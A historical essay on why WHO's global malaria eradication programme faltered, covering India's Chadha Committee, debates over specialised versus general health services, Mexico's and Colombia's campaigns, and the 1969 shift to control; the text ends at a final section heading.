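The usual estimate for India at independence in 1947 is 75 million malaria cases and 800,000 deaths a year. The parliamentary Public Accounts Committee (1984) compares this with 100,000 cases and no deaths in 1965. Some accounts give 100 million or 110 million cases for other years before the eradication programme. The earlier figures are all estimates of illness, whereas the 1965 figure presumably counts positive blood slides, so the true fall in cases was smaller than 750-fold.

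The improvement was still very large. Surveys found parasites in 3.9% of children in 1953–1954 and in 0.1% in 1960–1961. Malaria fell from 10.8% of all illness treated in hospitals and dispensaries to 0.4% by 1962. The later figures somewhat overstate the improvement because they also cover districts that had never had much malaria.

By 1963 more than half of India was in the consolidation phase, and areas with nearly 80 million people were due to enter maintenance in 1964. The government asked the Chadha Committee, a group of senior health officials, what the ordinary health services would need to take over.

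The Committee found that they were far from ready. Mysore had one medical institution for every 15,600 people, and Uttar Pradesh had one for every 50,000. Rural people generally used one only if they lived within about two miles of it. Many patients stayed at home and sent a relative to the dispensary for medicine, so staff there could not take a blood sample from the patient.

| What the Chadha Committee recommended | What it found |
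|---|---|
| A health worker for every 10,000 people, visiting every home monthly | No regular home visits for malaria outside the malaria service |
| A microscope and a laboratory technician at every primary health centre | Microscopes at quite a few centres, but no technicians and little use |
| A health inspector for every 20,000 to 25,000 people | One for every 53,000 in Punjab, and for every 40,000 to 60,000 in Uttar Pradesh |
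| Blood results within 72 hours | District laboratories short of staff and equipment |
| An extra medical officer in each district, trained in malaria | Two senior officers too busy to supervise rural staff |

The Committee wanted the basic staff in place by 31 March 1964, four months after its last meeting. It expected each health worker to visit 10,000 people a month, or 400 a day over 25 working days. That is about 80 households a day, which leaves only six minutes for each in an eight-hour day, including the walk between them. The worker was also supposed to help with smallpox, sanitation and health education. The Committee would have preferred one worker for every 5,000 people but thought the country could not afford it.

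Doctors were another weak point. Many believed that malaria had gone for good and resented taking blood from patients who did not appear to have it. Some medical students had never stained a slide for malaria parasites. Yet clinic slides from 1961 and 1962 showed 16,620 infections, most of them in patients who did not seem to have malaria. If those figures cover the same areas as the national totals, clinics found about 4.4 infections per 1,000 slides, compared with 2.6 for agents who went from house to house.

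The Committee applied the lesson to clinics, which it wanted to test every fever patient for the first two or three years, but not to home visits. The malaria service's agents had tested every fever, but the Committee told the new home visitors to take blood only from people with suspected malaria or a fever that nothing else adequately explained. This saved work but risked missing the kind of infection that clinics had been finding by testing more widely.

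Money was the greatest obstacle. Representatives of the states said that they could not pay for the extra staff, and the Chadha Committee asked the central government to do so. In 1966, according to the Mukerji Committee (1968), which reviewed the basic health services, the states still found it extremely difficult to pay for the maintenance phase, and this was endangering the work against malaria. The same health workers also had family planning duties, and the government now wanted a crash programme of family planning. *National Health Committees*, a summary by India's National Institute of Health and Family Welfare (NIHFW), judges the Chadha plan impracticable because workers with so many tasks could do neither malaria work nor family planning properly.

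India's programme had cleared malaria from 88% of the country's area by 1964, but local outbreaks began in 1965, according to Sharma and Mehrotra's *Malaria resurgence in India* (1986). The programme could not contain them because it was short of DDT. Cohen and colleagues put the shortfall at over 30% in 1965–1966, after an American commitment to supply the insecticide ended. Large areas that had reached the consolidation or maintenance phase had to return to the attack phase. Sharma and Mehrotra found that the outbreaks came before insecticide resistance was a serious problem.

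The parasites came partly from places that India had never cleared. Even after 12 to 14 years, spraying had failed to stop transmission among about 9% of the population, or nearly 40 million of some 440 million people. The areas in maintenance therefore always had a source of infection within the country.

Malaria also returned from the towns, where the programme relied on killing larvae because it could not spray every house in a large city. It left this work to local authorities, who lacked staff and larvicidal oil, and malaria spread from the towns into the countryside. The Mukerji Committee noted in 1966 that towns were getting too little attention, but it still described the eradication programme as very successful. It also advised against giving the basic health services spare capacity for future tasks, since there was no money for those tasks yet. That was sensible budgeting for routine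 work, but it left the services with little capacity to respond to an outbreak.

### Who should keep watch?

WHO and the Indian government concluded that infected travellers would keep arriving, so only permanent rural health services could prevent malaria from returning. The Chadha Committee thought eradication would last only if general health services could monitor every village. It also expected the same workers to help with smallpox, tuberculosis and leprosy, so that the cost would be spread across several diseases.

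Fred Soper thought that this would ruin the campaign. In Brazil in the 1920s, he had seen general health services take over a special programme against hookworm, an intestinal parasite. Litsios quotes his complaint that hookworm then "became another disease to treat" when a patient happened to visit the dispensary. Soper believed that general services inevitably concentrated on treating patients who came to them, and that their staff rarely visited homes outside the towns. He also thought that no poor country could afford to eradicate malaria and build a rural health system at the same time. He wanted the specialised service to continue, expanding from one cleared region to the next until it covered the world.

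Mohyeddin Farid, a senior WHO malariologist, agreed with him. He recalled a staff meeting in the early 1960s at which Carlos Alvarado, the head of WHO's eradication programme, explained the new policy using a full glass of water on a tray to represent the separate malaria service. Alvarado poured the water across the tray to show how general health services would reach everyone. Farid remarked that the water would evaporate "in no time at all".

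WHO never properly debated this. Soper stated his position plainly only in his diary. His public criticism was so vague that Litsios doubts that even his sympathisers understood how strongly he objected, so supporters of general health services did not have to answer him.

Ceylon fits neither side's account very well. It had a decent health infrastructure, compulsory case reporting and quick access to laboratory testing, so a lack of rural services is not an obvious explanation. Nor had general health services taken over the malaria work, since Ceylon was still in the consolidation phase, when WHO's plan left surveillance with the specialised service. No one acted quickly enough on the information available, and the government had disbanded many of the teams that could have. The loss of those teams gives some support to Soper, who wanted to keep a specialised force. But Ceylon also shows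 that a specialised service can lose its urgency as readily as a general one once there is almost no malaria left.

India provides better evidence for both. Clinic doctors ignored malaria unless a patient plainly had it, as Soper had predicted, and the overloaded health workers came close to Farid's evaporating water. But the outbreaks also showed how much damage malaria could do where rural services were weak, as WHO had warned. The handover probably did not start most of the outbreaks, because on the Chadha Committee's timetable general services would have taken over only 70 of 392 units in 1964–1965, shortly before the first ones. India was also short of DDT, so houses would have gone unsprayed whichever service was in charge.

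The specialised service Soper proposed instead would have had to stay in place until the last country finished eradication, and tropical Africa had no date for starting. In practice, he too was proposing a permanent service, with its own budget. Both sides needed money that would continue after malaria had become rare, and neither could say where it would come from.

Nájera and colleagues favour combining health workers based in each community, who detect malaria, with a disciplined campaign to deal with outbreaks. This suits both countries better than either approach alone. India's Chadha Committee proposed something similar in 1963. It credited the country's progress almost entirely to the malaria service's chain of supervision from the capital to the village. It wanted to keep a core of experienced malaria staff ready to go wherever cases appeared, and a stock of sprayers and DDT in each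 district. The plan was reasonable, but the states could not pay for it.

Gabaldón's programme in Venezuela prevented malaria from returning because its teams kept spraying every season instead of relying on general health services to keep the disease out. If Ceylon had done the same, it would probably have avoided the epidemic, but it would have needed to pay for spraying every year and find another insecticide once its mosquitoes became resistant.

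## Did confidence in one method keep the programme from correcting itself?

According to Litsios, Gabaldón's approach in Venezuela antagonised both Soper and WHO, even though Gabaldón had set up the first expert committee on malaria in 1946 and attended nearly all of its first fifteen sessions. The programme's leaders did not want countries to depart from the plan, even successfully. Nájera and colleagues attribute this to the leaders' assumption that malariologists already knew all they needed to. On that assumption, further research was unnecessary, and a country that adapted the plan to local conditions could only make it worse.

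In September 1955 a UNICEF regional director told the agency's Executive Board that control and eradication were as different as "night and day", and called control "a primitive technique". He was speaking to a board that controlled the money, and UNICEF's policy was less absolute. At the same session, it said it would support only control in tropical Africa. But the programme's managers shared his view of control, and it affected which methods they used, whom they hired and what they studied.

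### What the programme gave up

Before DDT, malariologists often designed their work around a single mosquito species. In Sumatra in the 1910s, Swellengrebel showed that altering particular breeding places could suppress the species that carried malaria there. The Scottish doctor Malcolm Watson was highly successful against malaria on plantations in Malaya. *Malaria control by commodities without practical malariology* (Baird, 2017) describes how abruptly the approach to malaria changed after 1945.

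The programme's planners dropped drainage and protection against bites, and came to regard both as distractions from eradication. They had some reason: halving the number of mosquitoes only halves transmission, and Watson had far more money for drainage than most rural districts could expect. But the effects of different methods multiply. If each case initially causes 60 others and spraying cuts that number 42-fold, each case still causes 1.4 others, and malaria persists. Draining half the breeding places as well lowers the number to 0.7, and malaria dies out. Drainage was therefore most useful where spraying had almost succeeded.

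The American campaign that had impressed so many delegates combined DDT spraying with drainage and the removal of breeding sites, according to *The importance of vector control*. Some countries probably also kept older methods during the global programme, since *The architecture and effect of participation* (Atkinson, Vallely and colleagues, 2011) describes teams draining wetlands near settlements.

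At first the planners also considered drugs redundant. Soper had gone further in 1947, advising Brazil's government to end its systematic drug treatment in malarious areas and spend the money on fighting mosquitoes. Russell partly disagreed, because he thought doctors had a duty to treat the sick.

The Mexican parasitologist Filiberto Malagón argues in *Malaria eradication in Mexico* (2008) that omitting treatment was inhumane and made no sense on the planners' own assumptions. If every mosquito fed within a week and then died on a sprayed wall, and all the larvae already in the water matured within a month and died the same way, transmission would stop in about 30 days. Treating everyone during that month would end malaria almost at once, instead of after years of spraying.

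Malagón is right that treatment would have spared people months of illness, but his timetable is too optimistic. About 85% of infections in Mexico were vivax, which can lie dormant in the liver. *A Research Agenda to Underpin Malaria Eradication* (Alonso, Brown and colleagues, 2011) points out that the programme had no drug that could clear such infections and was safe enough to give to whole populations. The only class of drugs that kills the dormant parasites can destroy red blood cells in people with a particular inherited enzyme deficiency.

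Aid reinforced the choice of method, because international money went only to countries that adopted the standard plan. Mexico paid 75% of its campaign's costs from 1956 to 1964, so in principle it had some freedom to depart from the plan. But the United States gave equipment and materials such as DDT rather than cash, so a ministry could not spend that aid on drains or clinics.

### Managers in place of malariologists

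The planners also changed who did the work. Malariologists had been field scientists who studied local problems and advised governments. Under the programme they had to manage thousands of workers and vehicles, which took up all their time. Nájera and colleagues write that the programme's leaders came to see experienced malariologists as unnecessary, or even harmful if they kept changing the strategy locally. The leaders preferred to appoint young people, whom WHO trained in Malaria Eradication Training Centres.

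Dozens of countries started campaigns within a few years, and there were probably too few experienced malariologists to run them all, so WHO had to train new people quickly. But WHO was wrong to treat the veterans' habit of questioning the plan as a fault. A new manager who had learned only the standard method would find it much harder than a veteran to recognise a district where that method could not work.

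The programme's separate chain of command also reduced outside criticism. D. A. Henderson, who later led WHO's smallpox campaign, recalls in the interview *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* that 500 to 600 international specialists provided the malaria programme's main direction. The heads of national malaria programmes reported to heads of state, bypassing health ministries. These programmes usually paid more than the ordinary health services and could recruit some of the best people. Henderson competed with the malaria programme for money and attention, so he was hardly a neutral observer. But the arrangement he describes would have made it easy to ignore a provincial doctor's doubts.

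Research shrank as well. The malariologist Ian McGregor, quoted by Nájera and colleagues, recalled that support for malaria research fell quickly throughout the world, and that training scientists seemed pointless when the disease was about to disappear. "It took 10 years and a war to halt this tragic trend," he wrote. The war was in Vietnam. As drug-resistant malaria spread in Southeast Asia, the US Army began an intense research programme in the late 1960s to find new drugs. The programme also studied the parasite's biology and the immune response to it.

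WHO kept some research going in the 1960s, coordinating the development of new insecticides and supporting the African pilot projects. But the gap between researchers and campaign staff outlasted the programme. In 1985 an evaluation in India found "a curious rivalry between the malaria programme and outside research bodies".

It is hard to say what additional research would have achieved in time. New drugs and insecticides take years to develop, so more money in 1956 might not have produced any before 1969. Local studies of mosquitoes were much quicker. The investigation on the Oaxaca coast in 1962 took four months, and a similar one before spraying began could have shown planners that some districts would need more than DDT.

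### Mexico's problem areas

Mexico's campaign is unusually well documented, thanks largely to Cueto's book *Cold War, Deadly Fevers* (2007), which Malagón reviews. Officials began without knowing how much malaria the country had. The accepted estimate was up to 2.5 million cases and 25,000 deaths a year, but few rural deaths had a doctor's diagnosis. Village clerks asked relatives for the cause of death, and malaria had about 22 popular names, which an expert at the health ministry translated into medical terms. Officials then multiplied the deaths by 100 to estimate cases.

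Malagón shows that the figures of 2.5 million cases and 25,000 deaths are inconsistent. Blood tests in 1958 found that only 14% of infections were falciparum, the species that causes most malaria deaths. Of 2.5 million cases, about 350,000 would therefore have been falciparum, and at one death per hundred cases, these would have caused about 3,500 deaths.

The poor baseline made the campaign's first results look better than they were. One person in six in the malarious areas had supposedly been infected before spraying, and one in 150 after a year of spraying, a 25-fold fall. Under the planners' own model, existing infections would fall only about fivefold in a year. New illnesses can fall faster than that, but some of the improvement probably came from the inflated starting estimate. A manager who saw such figures had little reason to suspect a problem.

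By 1960 malaria had almost gone from Mexico's Gulf coast but was still spreading in many places along the Pacific coast, from Sinaloa to Chiapas. Mexican officials began calling these places "problem areas" in 1961. The global programme recognised such areas only in the mid-1960s, after evidence emerged that mosquitoes there were avoiding DDT. This delay of about four years was roughly as long as UNICEF's regional director had expected a campaign to take to reach consolidation.

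Few people had been studying the mosquitoes. Wilbur Downs, who directed the Rockefeller Foundation's malaria work in Mexico from 1946 to 1952, complained that the government started DDT campaigns without first finding out how much malaria there was or which mosquitoes carried it. Soper thought that long, detailed studies would be necessary only if DDT failed. A Mexican official later said that a DDT programme did not require malariologists, engineers or entomologists.

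Soper's position saved money wherever DDT worked, but where DDT failed, studies would begin only after years of spraying had given mosquitoes time to become resistant. Mexico did begin systematic work on mosquitoes in 1955. However, its 1970 plan for six more years of eradication listed studies of how many mosquitoes there were, how long they lived and whether they bit people, but not of how many carried the parasite. Malagón considers this a serious omission, though it is more understandable where malaria had become rare, because staff might have had to dissect thousands of mosquitoes to find an infected one.

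Programmes could also have used the planners' model to detect failure early. If 40% of people carry parasites and spraying stops all new infections, about 8% should still carry them a year later. Blood tests on 400 people would then find about 32 infections. If they found 80, transmission would almost certainly be continuing. Vivax relapses and overlapping infections slow the decline, so managers would have needed to allow a margin. Testing infants born since spraying began would have avoided most of this problem. The planners used models to design the attack phase but not to revise the plan when results fell short. Ceylon's managers similarly had years of worsening figures and did not act on them.

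Advocates of eradication had explained away an awkward result before. Between 1946 and 1950, a campaign in Sardinia backed by the Rockefeller Foundation tried to exterminate the island's native malaria mosquito, *Anopheles labranchiae*. The mosquito survived, but malaria disappeared. Paul Russell had written to an Italian colleague that proof of failure would have great scientific value. But *Program to Eradicate Malaria in Sardinia, 1946–1950* describes how the foundation's health officials gradually recast the campaign as a success, which helped sustain the idea of eradication until 1955. This account was partly fair, since Sardinia showed that malaria could disappear while its mosquitoes remained, but it also made it easier to forget that the campaign had missed its stated goal.

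Mexico found the problem but could not solve it. In the problem areas, most of them poor villages near rivers, teams tried drug treatment, larvicides, engineering works and outdoor spraying, and in places doubled or tripled the DDT, but malaria persisted at a low level. The planners' early neglect of other methods therefore cannot fully explain the failure there, unless teams applied those methods badly or too late. Mexico continued its eradication campaign until 1986, by which time malaria had spread back across its former range.

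### Householders and the anthropologist

Spray teams needed people to let them in, empty their rooms and leave the sprayed walls untouched afterwards. At first many householders welcomed DDT because it also killed flies, cockroaches and bedbugs. That benefit faded as household insects became resistant, and people had less reason to cooperate once few of them caught malaria. If a tenth of households refused, spraying lost about as much effect as when teams missed a tenth of the villages.

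Nájera and colleagues report that people in remote areas often refused the programme's work for social and cultural reasons, which the programme generally disregarded. Most countries set up health education units but rarely gave them the means to be useful. *The Global Health System*, a review of malaria policy, lists local resistance to imposed measures among the reasons for abandoning eradication.

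Cora Du Bois, an anthropologist who worked for WHO in India in 1950, might have helped to anticipate such problems. She had been a wartime intelligence officer in Ceylon. She reported almost weekly to WHO's regional director, C. Mani, apparently without reply. Russell noted in his diary that Mani, himself a malariologist, did not like having an anthropologist involved in malaria work. This attitude predated the eradication programme, which began five years later, and it lasted. Litsios cites a later account that including an anthropologist in malaria control still seemed "bizarre" in the 1970s.

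While the programme was still running, a New Scientist article, *Malaria Eradication in Africa* (1962), warned that nobody could eradicate malaria in Africa just by saying "Let us spray!", and that a generous international agency could not impose eradication from outside.

The evidence that community participation would have reduced malaria is encouraging but limited. Atkinson and colleagues reviewed 60 papers published over six decades and found only four that tried to measure participation's effect on disease. All four reported significant reductions, and two of them studied malaria, in Zaire and Malaysia. The projects relied on local volunteers with proper training, supervision and supplies, which a poor rural district might have found as hard to provide as a spray team.

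### The case for stricter discipline

Soper and Farid drew nearly the opposite lesson, that the programme failed because its managers did not enforce the method strictly enough. Farid described mosquito control as a military operation in which there was no "democracy", because some measures had to be imposed. There is a case for such strictness, because one household's refusal also puts its neighbours at risk, and Soper had used strict, uniform discipline to expel *Anopheles gambiae* from Brazil.

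Uniform methods also make poor work easier to detect. If every district sprays the same dose on the same schedule, a supervisor can compare them and investigate the one that lags. A bad manager then has less room to blame local conditions than if each district chose its own dose and schedule. A standard procedure is easier to teach quickly, which mattered in countries with few specialists. Because spraying depended on near-total coverage, a manager who tolerated small lapses could ruin an otherwise good campaign.

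Plenty of evidence points to poor execution. When Mexico missed its five-year target, demoralised workers became careless, and malaria could spread again from the problem areas. Zanzibar's staff planned spraying for the wrong months. Paul Arguin of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention makes a related criticism in *Cold War, Deadly Fevers* (2008), his review of Cueto's book. He writes that Cueto disparages DDT, chloroquine and blood tests as "magic bullets" without offering a proven alternative, and treats the campaign's failure as proof that it was a bad idea.

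Evidence from Cambodia gives this view some support. The Cambodia Daily's *Veteran malaria expert fights on against tough opponent* profiles Yeang Chheang, a medical officer who helped to re-establish malaria control after the Pol Pot regime, and refers to "staggering reversals since the 1960s". A country emerging from that regime would have had trouble sustaining any method, however well it suited local conditions. But Yeang Chheang also reported a 60% drop in cases in one hard-hit area after staff distributed insecticide-treated nets. This result comes from one area in one year, but it suggests that giving up on nets had been premature, although treated nets were not available in the 1950s.

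A lack of discipline explains failures in districts where spraying could have worked, but not at Garki, where teams sprayed 99% of huts under close supervision and malaria continued. Soper's checks could establish whether an inspector had visited a house, but not whether the local mosquitoes rested on its walls. The programme needed to check both, and could have done so without relaxing discipline. A supervisor can strictly enforce a standard method while a separate team tests whether it is reducing infection. That team can tell a bad method from bad work only if the method is carried out well.

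### China outside the programme

China did not take part in the global campaign, so it offers a rough comparison. It relied on local epidemiological services, rooted in its communal organisation, to find and treat cases. These services attacked mosquitoes when they needed to eliminate a particular focus of transmission. Nájera and colleagues quote a description of this approach as "sensible semi-defiance of WHO dictates". By the mid-1980s WHO's Expert Committee recognised that China had virtually ended deaths from malaria.

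A later Chinese project shows how such work could gain people's cooperation. According to *Community engagement and population coverage in mass anti-malarial administrations*, staff of the existing primary care system held meetings and showed films in the villages before the work began, and provincial and national experts joined them in the field.

China's success is good evidence that a large country could make great progress without WHO's standard plan. It is weaker evidence that local freedom was the reason, because China also had firm political backing at every level and a state that could organise whole villages, with much the same discipline that Soper's campaigns relied on. Much of China also has cold winters, which limit transmission, so its methods might have achieved less in the African savanna.

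China's approach was also slow, and few donors in 1955 would have paid for a plan that took so long. In 2011, more than forty years after the global programme ended, Nájera and colleagues reported that China had eliminated malaria from most but not all of its territory. WHO has since certified the whole country as malaria-free, according to Raw Story's *Cambodia nears Khmer Rouge survivor's dream of eradicating malaria*.

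## Why did the money run out, and what did WHO decide in 1969?

Governments of malarious countries paid for most of the programme. Foreign aid mainly covered technical advice and imports such as insecticide, sprayers and vehicles. It came directly from the United States, from UNICEF, and from WHO, which relied heavily on the Malaria Eradication Special Account in the early years.

### Who paid

Colombia's accounts are unusually complete. *Costs and impact of the Malaria Eradication Campaign in Colombia, 1957-1969* (Padilla-Rodríguez and Olivera, 2025) puts the campaign's total cost at $41.8 million. Colombia paid 74% of this, about the same share as Mexico paid of its own campaign. UNICEF paid 17%, WHO and its regional office for the Americas paid 5%, and the US aid agency paid 3%, with all of the US money coming in 1958.

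In 1955 UNICEF estimated aid at 12 cents a year for each person protected. That was about right for Colombia, where aid averaged about 11 cents for each of the 7.7 million people at risk. But the full cost in 1959 was 52 cents per person, of which the government paid 42 cents. Its malaria budget had risen eightfold in three years, from about $400,000 to $3.2 million.

Worldwide costs are much less certain. Padilla-Rodríguez and Olivera give $764 million for the early phases and about $1.5 billion for the whole period, and describe the money as international support. The larger figure almost certainly includes what governments spent themselves, because contributions from UNICEF and the United States, the largest donor, come to less than $1 billion. UNICEF had expected to spend roughly $5 million a year. Its contribution peaked at $8.8 million in 1959, and even at that rate it would have given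 only $132 million in fifteen years. *Malaria Control in Developing Countries*, a 1982 report by the US government's auditors, the GAO, counts almost $678 million in American bilateral aid since the 1950s and $131 million through international organisations. Those American figures include more than a decade of spending after the programme ended.

American enthusiasm for eradication peaked in the late 1950s. In 1957 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles gave WHO a cheque for $5 million for the Special Account, and the United States gave another $2 million to the regional office for the Americas. WHO's working budget that year was $10.7 million, according to the United Nations yearbook. In a State of the Union speech reported by Time, President Eisenhower said that people now had the power to rid the earth of malaria.

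The United States supplied more than 85% of the Special Account, as Nájera and colleagues report. Contributions were voluntary, so WHO's ability to advise dozens of governments depended on the continued interest of the US Congress.

### Costs that did not fall with the disease

The cost of spraying depends on the number of houses, not the number of people who are ill. In 1959 Colombia's teams sprayed houses 2.36 million times, and the country reported 4,172 malaria cases. The campaign cost $4 million that year, or about $957 per reported case. Three years earlier, the government's malaria budget was about $6 per case.

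Cost per remaining case is a poor measure of value, because spraying was meant to prevent all the other cases. But a finance minister could see the bill for spraying and not the illnesses that spraying had prevented. It was also hard to cut spending without doing less work. Staff accounted for 77% of Colombia's own spending, so a smaller budget meant fewer visits to fewer houses.

Advocates had already answered this problem by presenting eradication as a temporary investment. Padilla-Rodríguez and Olivera note that problems with this argument emerged almost immediately. Surveillance turned out to be expensive, and advocates had not discounted future savings, so they had valued a dollar saved decades later the same as a dollar spent now.

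Suppose control costs $1 million a year indefinitely, while eradication costs $3 million a year for eight years and nothing afterwards. Without discounting, eradication pays for itself after 24 years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, control has a present value cost of $20 million and eradication $19.4 million, a saving of only $600,000. At 10%, control costs $10 million and eradication $16 million. At 5%, either two extra years of spraying or permanent surveillance at $250,000 a year would make eradication more expensive than control.

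This calculation leaves out the illness and death that eradication would prevent, which were always better reasons to attempt it than saving money. But the financial argument had helped persuade donors, and it depended on the programme keeping to its timetable.

### When the donors left

Historians give different years for the end of American support. Litsios (2020) writes that Congress decided to appropriate nothing more for malaria eradication after 1961. Nájera and colleagues write that American contributions to the Special Account stopped in 1963. Litsios (2008), in *The third ten years of the World Health Organization*, dates a dramatic fall in the account to 1965. These are probably stages of a single withdrawal: Congress stopped appropriating new money, payments continued from what it had already approved, and WHO then spent what was left.

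American aid against malaria continued after all of these dates. The United States gave about five times as much directly to countries as through international organisations, and India was still expecting American DDT in the mid-1960s. But WHO had much less money for technical assistance, just as more countries were running into problems that the standard plan did not cover.

Litsios attributes Congress's decision to frustration at the lack of quick results and to the growing appeal of family planning and smallpox control. *Rethinking malaria* adds that malaria eradication cost more per person than smallpox eradication. In December 1959, the US government's foreign aid agency had already appointed twelve experts to assess the campaign's progress and advise on America's future role in it.

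UNICEF's Executive Board had committed to supporting the campaigns in 1955, but its support was also weakening. In June 1961 Candau asked the Board to maintain its support, and it reaffirmed a $10 million ceiling for malaria projects. But contributions had already peaked in 1959, and Litsios found that nobody tried to reach the ceiling afterwards. Meanwhile, several experts, and even newspapers, argued that eradication needed ten times as much money.

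### Did lost funds cause the failure, or follow from it?

The order of events suggests some of both.

| Year | Money | Malaria |
|---|---|---|
| 1959–1960 | UNICEF's contribution peaks | Nicaragua faces resistance to both DDT and dieldrin |
| 1961 | Congress decides to end appropriations | Mexico identifies "problem areas"; WHO tells African governments to build health services first |
| 1963 | American payments to the Special Account stop | Ceylon has 17 cases; more than half of India is in consolidation |
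| 1965 | The Special Account shrinks sharply; India runs short of DDT | Outbreaks begin in India |
| 1967 | WHO is paying for malaria work from its regular budget | Ceylon's epidemic begins; El Salvador reports 82,960 cases |

Resistance, outdoor-resting mosquitoes and the intensity of African malaria had all hampered the programme before the American money stopped. More money would have helped mainly with resistance.

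Colombia's figures do not quite support Padilla-Rodríguez and Olivera's explanation for the collapse in spending between 1963 and 1965, which is that foreign donors withdrew as it became clear that the campaign would miss its goal.

| Year | Colombia's own funds ($ million) | International funds ($ million) | House sprayings (million) | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 3.23 | 0.77 | 2.36 | 4,172 |
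| 1961 | 3.19 | 0.77 | 2.13 | 16,974 |
| 1962 | 2.68 | 0.77 | 1.43 | 17,497 |
| 1963 | 1.30 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 17,898 |
| 1965 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 18,240 |
| 1966 | 2.46 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 22,148 |
| 1969 | 3.43 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 38,963 |

Between 1962 and 1965, international funds for Colombia fell by only 9%, while the country's own contribution fell by 74%. The figures are in dollars, so devaluation of the peso exaggerates the drop in Colombia's contribution, but the number of house sprayings also halved. Donors' loss of confidence may have influenced the government's decision, though their own payments hardly changed.

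Reported cases had also quadrupled between 1959 and 1961, while funding was steady and teams were reaching at least 95% of houses. Better case-finding might explain part of that rise. But cases kept rising after 1966, when the government restored most of the money. By 1969 the campaign was spending slightly more than in 1959 but completing fewer than half as many sprayings.

In Colombia, insecticide and other supplies had become more expensive, settlers were moving into malarious forest, violence kept spraying teams out of some districts, and many householders refused to let them spray. According to the survey done before the campaign, eradication would be very difficult in 30% of the country. The funding gap clearly did damage, since Colombia suspended the attack phase for three years, but malaria was already increasing when the gap began.

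The case for blaming a lack of money is stronger for India, where DDT ran short just as malaria returned to areas that spraying had cleared. Ceylon stopped spraying under WHO's rules, so larger donations to the Special Account would not alone have prevented its epidemic.

The loss of funds seems to have been more a result of the programme's slow progress than its original cause. But donors judged the campaign as a whole, so when they were disappointed by results in places where spraying could not end malaria, they also withdrew money still needed in places where it could.

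### The review and the resolution

D. A. Henderson recalls in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* that malaria work took 20% or more of all WHO's funds during the 1960s. Once voluntary contributions fell and the Special Account was lost, WHO had to pay the programme's operating costs from its regular budget, to which every member state contributes. Litsios writes that the Assembly then began to scrutinise the programme more closely and that pressure grew for a new strategy. There were also calls to merge malaria work into the basic health services, especially where eradication was not in sight.

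WHO's director-general, Candau, was also losing confidence. He had been one of the plan's main advocates in 1955, but according to Henderson, he had come to believe by 1966 that eradicating a disease was not possible.

In 1967, as more areas slipped back from consolidation to attack, the Assembly asked for a re-examination of the whole strategy. The two-year review found that the campaign had slowed, particularly after 1966. The reviewers also tried to assess how malaria and its eradication affected economies, but after fourteen years of spraying there was still too little reliable data to measure the economic benefit that Soper and other advocates had promised.

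The Assembly met in Boston in July 1969, in the middle of Ceylon's malaria epidemic. Until recently, Ceylon had been a model for training malariologists. Many delegates from developing countries wanted the global campaign to continue. They had good reason, since their governments had paid most of its cost and their people would live with whatever malaria remained.

On 24 July the World Health Assembly adopted resolution WHA22.39, *Re-examination of the Global Strategy of Malaria Eradication* (1969). It accepted that eradication did not yet seem feasible in some regions. The Assembly said governments there should control malaria with whatever means they had, as "a necessary and valid step towards the ultimate goal of eradication". Eradication programmes could continue elsewhere. The Assembly also described basic health services as crucial to eradication and asked WHO to find a way to evaluate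 the programmes' social and economic effects.

On paper, the 1969 resolution reaffirmed the goal of eradication and dropped the deadline. Many accounts nevertheless say that WHO gave up on eradication at this point. *Global Fight against Malaria*, for example, treats 1970 to 1999 as a period in which the goal had been abandoned.

Even so, dropping the deadline was a fundamental change. The deadline had justified a separate malaria service, reliance on a single method and a temporary burst of spending. Without it, governments had to work out what they could afford to do every year, much as Mark Boyd had advised in 1939.

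### What replaced the campaign

The Expert Committee, chaired by Farid, a committed eradicationist, met in October 1970 to work out the new strategy. It kept time-limited eradication for countries that could set a date. The others were to pursue control, which the Committee defined as reducing illness and death as far as local conditions and available resources allowed. In 1973 the Committee still called the global programme's achievements "most encouraging", but it now regarded malaria work as an integral part of the basic health services, an approach Soper had resisted for years.

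The new strategy required people who could study local malaria and choose between methods. National training centres had taught about 8,500 staff during the previous decade, but mostly to carry out the old plan. Nájera and colleagues add that years of routine work had driven many professionals out of malariology, and that unions made it hard for programmes to cut the number of spraymen.

Funding shrank further when UNICEF and other large agencies accepted that eradication would not be quick and moved their support to general health programmes. Recession in the early 1970s cut aid budgets, and oil shortages raised the price of insecticides, which were made partly from petroleum. The new approach, which was meant to be more flexible, therefore began with fewer resources.

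Many programmes responded by continuing to spray the areas they had protected best, to preserve past gains. After Ceylon, the fear of losing those gains was understandable, but the spraying concentrated money where there was least malaria. A strong La Niña, a periodic cooling of the Pacific that alters rainfall elsewhere, contributed to severe epidemics in the Indian subcontinent and Turkey in 1975 and 1976. Reported cases in the subcontinent rose from just under 2 million in 1972 to 6.5 million in 1976.

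In January 1975 WHO's Executive Board set up a committee to find out what had gone wrong since 1969. WHO's own staff gave it a frank paper. They thought the 1969 strategy was sound but admitted that WHO had failed to carry it out, because nobody involved had been "psychologically prepared to admit even partial failure". They concluded that it had probably been a mistake to keep global eradication as the objective when it plainly could not be achieved for decades.

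The paper reflected the views of Halfdan Mahler, a Danish tuberculosis specialist who had succeeded Candau in 1973. Mahler had once opposed, on technical grounds, a proposal to eradicate tuberculosis, and he saw the same problem with malaria. The committee softened his criticism and kept a reference to malaria's "ultimate eradication". But in their resolutions of 1975 and 1976, the Board and the Assembly no longer mentioned eradication and asked WHO to help countries take more realistic and flexible approaches. Lepes, who ran WHO's malaria work, complained that Mahler had not clearly explained how to organise such programmes.

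Mahler's larger answer was primary health care, which meant bringing basic treatment and prevention to every community through permanent local services. In 1978, an international conference at Alma-Ata, in the Soviet Union, adopted it as the way to achieve "Health for All". When Mahler presented the idea to the malaria Expert Committee the following year, the British malariologist Leonard Bruce-Chwatt told him that he was speaking to the converted, while Farid, who was also present, said nothing.

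The Committee's 1979 report still named worldwide eradication as the ultimate objective of malaria control. It also specified what individuals and communities should do in a disease control programme, which according to Litsios WHO had never done before. In 1980 WHO reduced its malaria eradication programme to a unit.

Malaria work could be carried out through primary health care, but the donors did not return. *The Global Health System* estimates that malaria control received $364 million in aid between 1975 and 1994, mostly bilateral. That is about $18 million a year across all malarious countries, less than five times what Colombia's campaign had cost in 1959, even before adjusting for inflation.

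## What did the programme achieve, and what has happened to malaria since?

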